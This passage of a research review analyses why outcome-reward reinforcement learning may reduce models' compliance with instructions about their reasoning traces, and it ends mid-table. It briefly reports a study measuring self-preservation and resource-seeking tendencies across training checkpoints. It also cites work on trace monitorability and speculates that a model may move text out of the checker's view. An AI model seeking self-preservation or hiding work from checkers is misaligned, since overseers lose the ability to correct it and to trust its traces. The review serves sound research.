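*The Entropy Mechanism* also fits the curve R = −a·e^H + b, where R is benchmark accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for the run. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, reaching a maximum of b − a when entropy is zero. If that holds, a downward slope in a plot of compliance against accuracy during training is poor evidence that compliance reduces accuracy. A decline in compliance caused entirely by falling entropy would produce the same slope.

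Researchers disagree about which part of the algorithm is responsible. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy to repeated training on tokens that were already nearly certain. In its experiments on three models, entropy gradually fell under ordinary training but rose when the researchers excluded such tokens in correct outputs from the updates. The stock phrases that reasoning traces tend to open with might well consist of such tokens.

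Clipping is another possible cause of the fall in compliance. GRPO samples outputs from a slightly older copy of the model, and clipping limits how far an update can raise a token's probability relative to that copy, commonly to 1.2 times. A token with a probability of 2% therefore reaches the limit at 2.4%, whereas one at 80% can rise to 96%. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Rewards* that this favours behaviours that were already common.

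Qwen2.5-Math models often write program code in their traces without running it. When they were trained with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness, the share of traces with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. With a random reward, every feature of a trace has an expected success gap of exactly zero, so a large stylistic change can happen even when neither style has a higher expected reward. The majority style grew, as loss of variety predicts. Random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correctness. Random and similarly uninformative rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

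Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping caused the gain in accuracy. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculate that in total it contributed at most about a seventeenth as much to the updates as the unclipped part did. In their own runs with random rewards, accuracy often improved with clipping switched off and could decline with it on. They do agree that clipping reduces variety, as entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The covariance formula predicts no change in entropy under a random reward because it leaves clipping out.

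Both papers support the effect on variety, which is the part that matters for compliance. The evidence for an effect on trace instructions is still indirect, because none of these experiments included such instructions. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Ettinger and colleagues' recipe for Olmo 3 already raises the upper clipping limit, a change known as clip-higher. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* describes it as a way to let unlikely tokens in good outputs gain probability. Two otherwise identical runs, one with the ordinary limit and one with the higher one, could show whether compliance falls less when the model keeps more of its variety.

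Measuring compliance at each checkpoint would also help distinguish a real decline from luck. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studied a different behaviour in Olmo 3's saved checkpoints, points out that comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss a rise followed by a fall. It suggests that reinforcement learning may narrow a model's behaviour around the reasoning patterns that earn reward. Such narrowing should produce a steady decline in compliance from one checkpoint to the next, while luck should produce irregular rises and falls.

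### Habits from prompts without trace instructions

Habits learned on plain prompts can carry over to prompts with trace instructions because the same parameters produce the traces for both. For one small step on output o to prompt x, the effect on some other output o′ to another prompt x′ is approximately

Δ log π(o′ | x′) ≈ η · A(x, o) · ⟨ ∇ log π(o′ | x′), ∇ log π(o | x) ⟩

The angle brackets are a dot product, which is large and positive when the two gradients point the same way. Suppose x is a plain algebra problem and x′ is the same problem with a one-sentence instruction at the end not to use commas. The model would probably use much of the same computation to produce a trace full of commas after either prompt, so reinforcing that trace after x also makes it more likely after x′. The formula does not include the success gap on x′.

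*JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes how models trained mainly on final-answer rewards drift towards a searching style, in which they list tentative branches, revise intermediate steps and explicitly correct themselves. If this habit carries over, it would make it harder for models to keep to a strict word limit or obey an instruction not to write "wait" or "alternatively". Compliance with an instruction to check the result before answering might rise without any training on it. Instructions about capital letters have little to do with searching, but they conflict with the way nearly every word is written in the reinforced traces.

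The best direct evidence is the Gemma experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues. The model's habit of reasoning in Chinese spread from B questions to A questions, even though it led to refusals there. But the model was small, and the researchers had deliberately given it two competing policies that differed only by a label, which probably made transfer unusually easy.

Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. They used reinforcement learning on prompts that weren't about instruction following, and scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. The two findings may be compatible if habits transfer strongly only between similar prompts. A mathematics problem with a trace instruction closely resembles one without, whereas most IFEval prompts resemble neither. If so, training on plain mathematics would lower trace compliance more on mathematics prompts than on, say, requests for travel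 advice.

A penalty for diverging from the starting model offers limited protection. Developers compute it on outputs to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly measure how behaviour changes on other prompts. A model could stay close to the starting model on plain problems while diverging more on prompts with trace instructions. The penalty would help on those prompts only to the extent that its restraining effect carries over to them, as habits learned in training do.

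### Longer traces

Reinforcement learning often lengthens reasoning traces, as it did for R1-Zero. Longer traces can lower compliance because they give the model more chances to break a rule and put more text between the instruction and what the model is currently writing.

Longer traces lower compliance with prohibitions and length limits, even when the model follows the instruction just as carefully at each token. Suppose a model told to avoid commas slips at random, on average once every 2,000 tokens. A 500-token trace then has a 78% chance of containing no comma, and a 4,000-token trace has a 14% chance. Longer traces have the opposite effect on an instruction to mention a particular keyword, because they give the model more chances to include it. Length shouldn't affect compliance with an instruction about the opening words.

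Researchers have mostly studied the second effect, and they have studied it in answers rather than in reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics prompts, each with one to three checkable instructions about the response, such as a word limit, a language or a closing phrase. Fu, Gu and colleagues grouped the outputs of three models into six bins by trace length and found that compliance declined as traces got longer. But traces tend to be longer on harder problems, and average compliance across 23 models was lower on AIME problems than on school arithmetic. The decline across bins could therefore reflect problem difficulty.

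A second experiment avoids that problem by changing the length directly. On the arithmetic problems, Fu and colleagues appended the word "Wait" whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to end its trace, making it continue between two and eight times. The average share of instructions satisfied fell steadily as the number of interruptions grew. Difficulty can't explain this decline because the problems stayed the same, but repeated interruptions also produce odd text, which this one small model may handle badly.

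Fu and colleagues suspected that the instruction was too far from the final answer, so they added "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the instruction.

| Model | Prompts with all instructions followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% → 21.7% | 31.7% → 22.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% → 59.3% | 70.0% → 63.8% |

For a third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the average share of instructions satisfied rose by less than one point, to 33.1%, while correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. The improvement for Qwen3-32B is large enough to suggest that the model could follow many of the instructions it had missed. Distance may not be the reason, though, since repeating an instruction also emphasises it. Repeating the instruction early in the trace could separate the two effects. The fall in accuracy doesn't show that following the instructions made the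 mathematics harder, because interrupting a finished trace with unrelated text might also lower accuracy. Repeating a neutral sentence at the same point would measure that effect.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, looked for dilution inside the model. They first found that asking models to reason step by step before answering usually made the answers less compliant. IFEval scores fell for 13 of 14 models, for example from 75.2% to 59.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For every token of an answer, they averaged the weight on the words of the prompt that state an instruction. The drop in attention caused by reasoning is

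Δβ = β(answer without reasoning) − β(answer after reasoning)

where β is that average over the whole answer. Δβ was positive in most cases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct it was larger on average where reasoning had made compliance worse than where reasoning had improved it, particularly in the early and middle layers.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because attention weights sum to one over all visible tokens. If the model spread its attention evenly over a prompt of 100 tokens, each would receive 1%. After 900 tokens of reasoning, each would receive 0.1%, even if the model treated instructions the same as before relative to other text. We would therefore expect a positive Δβ anyway. The difference between good and bad outcomes is more informative, but it's a correlation, since Li and colleagues didn't test whether raising the attention on instructions restored compliance.

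Li and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed instructions, which conflicts with the results from MathIF. The most likely explanation is that the two studies covered different ranges of length. Li and colleagues mostly tested ordinary models prompted to think step by step, which probably wrote fairly short reasoning, while Fu and colleagues tested reasoning models with up to 16,384 tokens per output. Dilution might have a noticeable effect over thousands of tokens but not over hundreds. Alternatively, length may matter little, and the correlation across MathIF's length bins may come mostly from difficulty and the effect of the forced continuations mostly from disruption.

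Both papers measure compliance in the answer, after the reasoning has finished. An instruction about the trace applies from the first token, when no reasoning yet separates the instruction from the text it governs. If distance from the instruction weakens compliance, models should comply at the start of a trace and lapse later. The rambling remark in DeepSeek-R1's five-word trace came at the beginning, so distance can't explain that failure. Recording where the first violation occurs in each failed trace would be easy and would provide good evidence about whether length causes the failures.

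### Rewards for the style of the answer

Developers also train on instructions about the answer, and these can change the trace as well. Such a change is called spillover: a reward that applies only to the final answer alters the text before it. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) sets out the usual arrangement, in which the model samples a trace z, then a response y given that trace, and training maximises the expected score of the response. Applying the policy gradient to this objective gives two terms:

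∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) ) ]

The first term reinforces traces that tend to precede high-scoring answers. Suppose the instruction is "reason in French and answer in English", and the model solves the problem equally often in either language but sometimes answers in French after reasoning in French. If a checker rejected French answers, English traces would earn more reward, and training would reduce compliance with the instruction to reason in French. If the instruction were to reason and answer in French, the same effect would increase compliance. In both cases there is a success gap in reward but not in mathematical accuracy. So a fair test of whether compliance falls because it lowers reward has to measure the difference in reward, which may depend on more than accuracy.

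The second term trains only the answer, but it adjusts parameters that are also used to generate the trace. A model that has practised writing answers without commas might find it easier to write traces without them. It might also learn that such instructions apply only to the answer, since it can draft with commas in the trace, remove them at the end and still get the full reward. Over tens of thousands of prompts, this could become a habit that carries over to prompts whose instructions do apply to the trace.

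Observations suggest a fairly sharp separation between reasoning traces and answers. *JudgeRLVR* describes traces that contain all the details of a lengthy search, followed by solutions that set out a clear logical argument. If style spilled over freely, the traces should be tidier or the solutions messier. Kwon and colleagues also found a gap between compliance in traces and in answers, which suggests that the ability to follow instructions in answers transfers only partly to traces. Neither observation shows what the traces would have looked like without rewards for the answer, so some spillover in either direction remains possible.

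Olmo 3 is a natural place to look for this effect. Ettinger and colleagues use a different checker for each type of training problem. The math checker compares the final result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0, and the code checker runs tests on the program. The training mixes also include between 30,000 and 38,000 prompts with precise instructions that a program can check. The reward in their formula, r(x, y), is the score that the relevant checker gives to response y, but the formula doesn't show whether the instruction checker reads the reasoning trace along with the answer.

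The interpretation of Olmo 3's compliance depends on whether the checker reads the whole output or only the answer. If it reads everything, the model loses reward on those prompts when its trace breaks an instruction, so the claim that compliance earns no credit is false for that part of its training. Compliance should then rise, at least for the kinds of instruction in the data. If the checker reads only the answer, any change in trace compliance on those prompts is spillover or one of the other effects. Removing the trace before checking takes a line or two of code, so two training recipes with identical descriptions could have opposite effects.

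The table compares these causes with the effect of lower accuracy. Its last two columns assume that each cause acts alone, which wouldn't happen in a real run.

| Possible cause | What determines the change | Compliance should fall most for | Compliance should hold or rise for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying lowers accuracy | Success gap, and how much compliance varies at the start | Instructions that make problems harder, such as tight word limits | Instructions that don't affect accuracy or improve it |
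| Luck | Number and size of groups | No particular kind, though on average slightly for those with high starting compliance | Those with low starting compliance, slightly |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | Weight of the penalty | None, below the starting rate on training prompts | All, near their starting rates |
| Loss of variety | How usual a complying trace is for the model | Instructions that the model mostly ignored at the start | Instructions that it mostly followed |
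| Habits from plain prompts | Conflict with the usual style, and similarity to the training prompts | Unusual formats, short traces, and bans on common reasoning words | Instructions that match the habit, such as checking the result |
| Longer traces | Growth in length during training | Prohibitions and length limits, with violations late in the trace if distance is the cause | Required keywords and opening phrases |
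| Rewards for the style of the answer | Whether trace and answer instructions agree | Trace instructions that conflict with the required answer style | Trace instructions that match it |

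## Training experiments that track compliance

Fu and colleagues tested released models on MathIF. They also trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, using reinforcement learning, imitation of long reasoning traces, or both, and measured how well each version followed instructions. Few other experiments separate the training stages this clearly. But MathIF seems to be a benchmark about answers, so its relevance to reasoning traces depends on which text its checker evaluates.

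### Which text MathIF checks

MathIF's instructions refer to the "response", for example by telling the model to use no commas in its entire response. Fu and colleagues don't state whether their checker removes the reasoning trace first. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the instructions as applying to the complete mathematical response, which could include or exclude the trace. Kwon and colleagues cite MathIF among the benchmarks that constrain only the main response.

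The scores support that interpretation. Qwen3-32B followed 61% of MathIF's single instructions, many of which concern capital letters, commas, bullet points or language. In *ReasonIF*, none of the six models wrote a trace in all capitals when told to. A score as high as 61% would be hard to explain if MathIF's checker also covered traces.

MathIF almost certainly measures compliance in answers. It is still relevant because a mathematics reward does not depend on the answer's wording or layout, or on the trace. If compliance declines wherever it is not rewarded, it should decline in both answers and traces, though perhaps at different rates.

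The before-and-after comparisons may give an easier test to models that learn during training to mark where their reasoning ends and their answer begins. Fu and colleagues note that several released Qwen2.5 models don't use such markers. If the untrained models don't either, the checker reads all of their working, whereas it reads only what comes after the markers in a model that has learned to use them.

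### Four models, five versions of each

Fu and colleagues took their training problems from DeepScaler, a set of about 40,000 math problems. For the imitation runs, they had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, solve the problems and kept about 18,000 traces that reached the right answer within 8,192 tokens. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, either after imitation or directly on the starting model. A variant of the direct run added a reward of 0.1 for putting the reasoning between markers.

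The table gives strict compliance, the percentage of prompts on which the model followed every instruction. The last row averages the rows above.

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome-only RL | RL with format reward | Imitation only | Imitation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 9.52 | 10.95 | 7.86 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 10.48 | 14.52 | 7.86 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 8.33 | 7.62 | 7.86 | 7.14 |
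| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 7.85 | 7.86 | 8.09 | 8.57 |
| Average | 11.25 | 9.05 | 10.24 | 7.92 | 7.80 |

Fu and colleagues describe a slight but consistent drop in compliance after outcome-only reinforcement learning. Three of the four models lost between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points, which is between two and eight of the 420 prompts. Those drops could easily be chance, because the difference between two scores near 10% has a standard error of about 2 points with that many prompts.

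Qwen2.5-7B is different. It followed all the instructions on 67 prompts before training and on 44 afterwards, a drop of 5.5 points with a standard error of about 2.3. Chance alone would seldom produce a drop that large. But this one model accounts for 23 of the 37 prompts that the four models lost in total, so the evidence that outcome-only reinforcement learning lowers compliance in this experiment comes mostly from a single training run. (These standard errors treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the same prompts before and after might narrow them, while repeating the training with different random seeds would probably widen them.)

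Imitation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's compliance by 8.1 points, more than three standard errors. For three of the four models, compliance also ended lower after imitation than after outcome-only reinforcement learning. The difference between the two methods is less certain than the drop. It is 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.1 points on average, each only slightly more than its standard error. On a looser score that gives credit for each instruction followed, compliance is lower after imitation for all four models, with the largest gap again for Qwen2.5-7B (21.0% against 27.3%).

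In the imitation column, the four models complied on 33, 33, 33 and 34 prompts, even though they differed in size and starting ability. This rate, about 8%, may be how often a model satisfies the instructions by accident, since almost any long solution meets a minimum word count and avoids a rare forbidden word. If so, three of the models had little compliance to lose from the start. The final column would also be weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning after imitation, because a score already at its floor can't drop much further.

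Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.5% with the format reward and 10.5% without it. The gap is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance, and the reward made almost no difference to the two Math models. The reward was unrelated to the instructions in MathIF. If it did protect Qwen2.5-7B's score, it may have done so by moving the model's calculations inside the markers, where text isn't checked.

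The training problems in these runs included no instructions about format, so any change in compliance on MathIF must have carried over from training on plain prompts. Even a clear drop would therefore not show whether compliance falls fastest where following instructions lowers accuracy.

### Changing the length limit

A second set of runs starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The model uses reasoning markers, so the checker should apply to the same part of the output before and after training. Fu and colleagues trained it for three epochs on the DeepScaler problems with a pure outcome reward, varying only the maximum output length. Outputs that exceeded the limit were cut off and received no reward.

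| Length limit in training | Strict compliance (%) | Average mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.14 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 39.82 |

None of the trained versions differs from the starting model by much more than one standard error. The gap between the shortest and longest limits is 4.8 points, a little under two standard errors. The trend is also less consistent than Fu and colleagues describe, since strict compliance was slightly higher with the 4,000-token limit than with the 2,000-token one.

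A released model from another team provides some support for the drop in the 8,000-token run. DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview, which that team trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, scores 14.5% on MathIF.

If the trend is real, it suggests that trace length is a more likely cause than the lack of a reward for following instructions. None of the four rewards scored compliance with MathIF's instructions, yet compliance rose in one run and fell in the others. Shorter traces bring the instruction closer to the answer. They also make the model more likely to reach an answer before the benchmark's limit of 16,384 tokens, and an output cut off before the answer can't end with a required phrase. Reporting how many outputs were unfinished would help separate these effects.

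### Imitation as a competing cause

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared imitation and reinforcement learning on larger models that already followed instructions fairly well. They ran GRPO for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems, sampling 16 responses per prompt. For imitation, they used 40,000 correct mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B. A further Qwen run added 5,000 coding problems to the reinforcement learning data. The table shows scores on IFEval.

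| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | RL on mathematics | RL on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 | not run |

Training by imitation cut both models' scores by about two thirds. Reinforcement learning lowered Qwen's score by 6.6 points, probably a real drop given that IFEval has about 540 prompts, and left Gemma's nearly unchanged. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) had reported that models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics keep their other abilities better than models trained by imitation. Cheng and colleagues took their mathematics data from that project, so the two results aren't fully independent.

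The comparison isn't entirely fair to imitation, because its learning rate was 50 times as high as the one for reinforcement learning, and some of the damage may come from larger updates. The drop of more than 40 points is also large enough that the scoring method may have contributed. If the imitated solutions taught the models to write long reasoning and the IFEval checker didn't remove it, a single comma in that reasoning would fail a no-commas prompt.

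Cheng and colleagues explain the difference between the methods with a simplified model, in which the language model first picks a strategy z and then carries it out. Let S be the set of strategies with the most support from the training problems, where a strategy gains support from each problem it can solve. If reinforcement learning runs to convergence with a vanishingly small penalty for leaving the starting model, each strategy in S ends with probability

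π_RL(z | x) = π₀(z | x) / π₀(S | x)

where π₀ is the starting model, and every other strategy ends with probability zero. As in the result by Shenfeld and colleagues, whatever survives keeps its original proportions. Imitation has the same form of result, except that support comes only from the strategies that the examples actually used.

Strategy here means an approach to a problem, such as exhaustive search, not a style of writing. Suppose the result also held for style, and a model wrote without commas 30% of the time when asked. If both styles solve all the training problems, both belong to S, and the rate stays at 30% under reinforcement learning. Imitation reduces the rate to zero if every example solution has commas. If leaving out commas made a few training problems unsolvable, reinforcement learning would also eventually reduce the rate to zero, so in this theoretical model neither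 method reliably preserves compliance with an instruction that lowers accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues attribute Gemma's broader forgetting under imitation to the Qwen solutions being further from Gemma's own style. The IFEval results weaken this explanation, because the two models lost almost the same amount, 44 points for Qwen and 45 for Gemma.

Released models also show large drops in instruction following after fine-tuning on long reasoning traces alone. Fu and colleagues compared three chat models with reasoning models that other teams had made from them in this way. IFEval scores fell from 90.4% to 78.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 81.0% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 80.0% to 57.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. An outcome reward can't have caused these drops, because the teams didn't use reinforcement learning for reasoning.

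Whether imitation raises or lowers compliance depends on the examples. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on traces that obeyed trace instructions, its trace compliance on *ReasonIF* rose from 11% to 27%. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) generated traces from four open models without any trace instruction, edited the traces to obey such an instruction, and fine-tuned each model on 240 edited traces. Average compliance with a different set of trace instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

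The effect of an outcome reward on other properties of traces can also depend heavily on what the model imitated beforehand. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured how much the reasoning mattered to the answer. The score fell from about 0.1 in the untrained model to about 0.05 after training with an outcome reward alone. When the model was first fine-tuned on 64 or more expert traces, the score was about 0.4 at the end of the same kind of training.

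Imitation may also explain why models break many trace instructions at the first word. Van Deventer and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think both give the token "Okay" a probability above 99% at the start of a trace. On tasks such as writing in capitals or numbering each sentence, about 98% of failed traces broke the rule at the first token. It would be surprising if reinforcement learning had independently led two developers' models to the same word. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model had two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and QwQ-32B comes from the developers of Qwen3. If most of the teachers' traces open with "Okay", fine-tuning would teach it directly. Comparing the opening word in Olmo's checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning would settle whether the habit came from fine-tuning.

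### Compliance at successive checkpoints

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measures trace compliance at several points during a reinforcement learning run, which few studies do. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. Because trace length affects compliance, they also report figures corrected for length.

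| Training step | Trace compliance (%) | After correcting for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.17 | |
| 100 | 8.64 | 6.51 |
| 200 | 9.05 | 6.07 |

Trace compliance nearly tripled even though nothing in the reward concerned the instructions. Length explains between a third and a half of the rise, and the rest has no obvious explanation. The run is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always lowers trace compliance. It is only weak evidence against reward indifference, because the reward depended on one feature of the trace and a model that starts at 3% has little room to fall.

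Released models don't show a simple decline either. Nishimura-Gasparian cites trace compliance of 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and writes that OpenAI seems at least slightly uncertain why it rose. The cause could be more reinforcement learning, less of it, or something unrelated, and we can't tell which without knowing how the models' training differed.

Olmo 3's published checkpoints would suit a better study, especially since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the model's reinforcement learning had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a study should use many checkpoints, because a behaviour can become more common and then less common during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tracked a tendency to seek things like resources or self-preservation as a means to other goals. This tendency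 appeared in 25% of outputs after fine-tuning, 38% after preference training and 46% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then ended below where it started. With only 76 test items, some of the movement is noise.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints and warns that they differ in training data as well as method, so comparing stages can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

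### Adding a run that rewards compliance

If a controlled experiment found that outcome-only training lowered trace compliance by ten points, it would show that the training caused the drop, but not how. The cause could be the lack of credit for complying, but the same run would also make the traces longer and less varied and strengthen habits from mathematics, any of which could lower compliance.

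A second run with the same starting model, prompts and number of updates could separate these possibilities. Its prompts would include trace instructions, and it would reward following them as well as getting the right answer. If compliance fell in the first run and rose in the second, the lack of reward for compliance would be enough to explain the drop. If it fell in both, some other effect of training would be strong enough to outweigh a direct reward for complying. A third run with random rewards would show how much compliance changes when the reward carries no information.

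A large rise in compliance in the second run wouldn't show that outcome rewards made released models less compliant. The reward in that run might be repairing damage from imitation training, or teaching something the model had never learned. To find out, researchers would also have to measure compliance before and after imitation training.

Most existing experiments that reward compliance use instructions about the answer rather than the reasoning. *ImpRIF* (2026) reports that imitation, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence all improved instruction following when the examples and the reward both covered it. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) rewarded Command R7B for meeting checklists of requirements. The model's IFEval score rose substantially, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of contest problems, rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points although the training contained no mathematics. Rewarding compliance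 therefore needn't reduce mathematical ability, at least when the instructions apply to the answer.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses MathIF's instructions and includes compliance in the reward, but it mainly compares ways of combining several checks. In a small programming task with 60 checks, rewarding the share of checks passed produced programs that passed 98% of them on average, but one check passed only 0.03% of the time. Rewarding average compliance in the second run could likewise leave a difficult trace instruction mostly unlearned, so an experiment should report results for each instruction separately.

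A rough version of the comparison may already be possible with Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. One version trained on mathematics and another on instruction following. The choice of training task can have large side effects. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the instruction-following version gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of prompts in one safety benchmark, compared with 35.1% for the mathematics version and 39.0% for the base model. Measuring trace compliance in the same models would take little work, but the two versions trained on different prompts, so the reward might not explain any gap between them.

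## What happens when the reward does look at the trace

Several developers have rewarded a single property of the reasoning trace, usually its language or its length. If models ignore trace instructions because complying earns nothing, such a reward should protect the rewarded property. The earlier formula for compliance also shows how large the reward has to be. Suppose an output earns a bonus b whenever its trace complies, on top of the reward for a correct answer. The pull on the compliance logit becomes

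dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀ + b)

Compliance rises whenever the bonus for following an instruction exceeds the drop in success rate that following it causes. A bonus of 0.1 would increase compliance with an instruction that lowers accuracy by five percentage points, but not with one that lowers it by twenty.

The same algebra covers instructions that earn no bonus. Let D be 1 when a trace satisfies a second, unrewarded instruction and 0 otherwise. Its covariance with the total reward is

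Cov(D, R + bC) = Cov(D, R) + b · Cov(D, C)

The bonus affects the second instruction only through the last term, which measures how often the two kinds of compliance occur together among outputs for one prompt. Rewarding French traces should not improve compliance with a ban on commas unless French traces contain fewer commas. Rewarding short traces should improve it, because a short trace has less room for commas. The formula leaves out the possibility that a model learns something more general, such as that instructions apply to its trace as well as its answer.

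### DeepSeek-R1's language reward

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a trace, probably because its base model had trained mostly on those two languages. To prevent this in R1, DeepSeek rewarded the share of the trace written in the target language, presumably that of the question, during both rounds of reinforcement learning. If a correct answer earned 1, a trace entirely in the wrong language lost as much reward as a wrong answer, which would outweigh almost any difference in success rate between languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the language reward caused only a "slight degradation" in performance, and DeepSeek kept it because it made the traces easier to read.

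On *ReasonIF*, R1 followed all 52 instructions to reason in a particular language, but none of the instructions to reason in JSON (a structured data format) or in capital letters. This seems to match what reward indifference predicts, since the model obeyed the one kind of instruction that resembles something its training rewarded.

But all six models that Kwon and colleagues tested scored zero on JSON and capitals, so R1's zeros are weak evidence of whether the language reward affected how well R1 followed other instructions.

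R1's perfect language score is harder to dismiss. R1 was clearly following the instruction, since 32 of the 52 prompts asked for French, Arabic, Russian, Spanish or Hindi. Another 14 asked for English, so a model that ignored the instruction and always reasoned in English would score 27%. All six models scored above that, but the lowest-scoring may not have been following the instruction much.

But DeepSeek rewarded R1 for matching the language of the question, not for obeying an instruction. The questions in *ReasonIF* are in English, so that reward would favour English even when the instruction asks for French. DeepSeek also warns that R1 may reason in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese. R1 may therefore reason in English when asked a question in Hindi, even though it reasons in Hindi when told to. This makes it doubtful that the reward explains why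 R1 follows the instruction, since the reward was aimed at matching the question's language.

There are at least two other explanations. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of conversational traces before reinforcement learning began, and each of those traces may already have been in a single language. Instructions about language may also be easier to follow than instructions about other formats. Pretraining text includes whole documents in French but hardly any mathematics in capitals, and once a trace opens with a French sentence, the most likely continuation is more French. A model can also remark on the instruction in French and still be following it, but if it remarks in ordinary lower case that it has to use capitals, it has already broken the rule.

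DeepSeek must have trained a version without the language reward to measure how much the reward hurt performance. Testing that version on the same 52 prompts would show how much of the perfect score depends on the reward.

### The same training with and without a language reward

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into five languages, trained small chat models on the translations with GRPO, and measured what share of the words in each output was in the question's language. With a reward for correct answers alone, some models abandoned that language almost completely and reasoned in English, which the paper calls cross-lingual collapse.

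Llama-3.2-3B collapsed when trained on Ukrainian problems, and the researchers repeated that run with several changes.

| Training on Ukrainian problems | Accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Added bonus of up to 0.5, in proportion to Ukrainian words | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| Added bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1 | 85.0 |
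| Correct answers only, mostly English outputs discarded | 63.8 | 88.0 |
| Correct answers only, less random sampling | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Correct answers only, problems in four languages | 63.5 | 79.6 |

The first four rows are the best evidence so far that rewarding a trace property can preserve it. The starting model and problems were the same, and the reward made the difference between 0.3% and more than 80%. The bonus kept Ukrainian near its starting level, so it preserved an existing behaviour, whereas many rewards for compliance would have to teach a new one.

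The proportional bonus was also large enough to outweigh the benefit of switching to English. Before training, the model answered 80% of the problems correctly in English and 54% in Ukrainian, so switching would add roughly 26 points of accuracy, or 0.26 of reward. Going from 83% Ukrainian to none would reduce the bonus by about 0.41. However, accuracy improved by only 9 points with the proportional bonus, compared with 17 without it.

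The last three rows complicate the explanation, because the model kept reasoning mostly in Ukrainian even though the reward did not depend on language. Discarding the English outputs still selected traces by language, but less random sampling only made English attempts rarer, so training had fewer chances to reinforce them. So a lack of credit for Ukrainian was not enough to cause the collapse. The model also had to try English often enough to be rewarded for it, as the factor p(1 − p) implies. The four-language mixture is harder to explain, particularly because a mixture of just Ukrainian and Korean left no Ukrainian at all.

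None of this involved an instruction about the trace. The example prompt in the paper is a Korean problem with a request to solve it step by step, and it doesn't mention language. The models also didn't separate a trace from an answer, so the measurements cover the whole output. Adding "reason in Ukrainian" to the same training prompts would directly test trace compliance, and would take little compute with models this small.

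### Which languages collapsed

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes training three models on five languages each. Seven of the fifteen combinations ended with less than 15% of words in the language of the question, and the other eight kept more than 80%. The paper relates this split mainly to how much text in each language the models saw in pretraining. But Qwen2.5-1.5B kept its Ukrainian and lost its Thai, while Llama lost its Ukrainian and kept most of its Thai.

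The covariance formula does better. The published figures allow a rough estimate of both its factors before training: the share of English words in the outputs, and the difference in accuracy between English problems and their translations. The table gives seven of the fifteen cases.

| Model and language | English words at the start (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Estimated pull towards English | Words in the question's language (%) |
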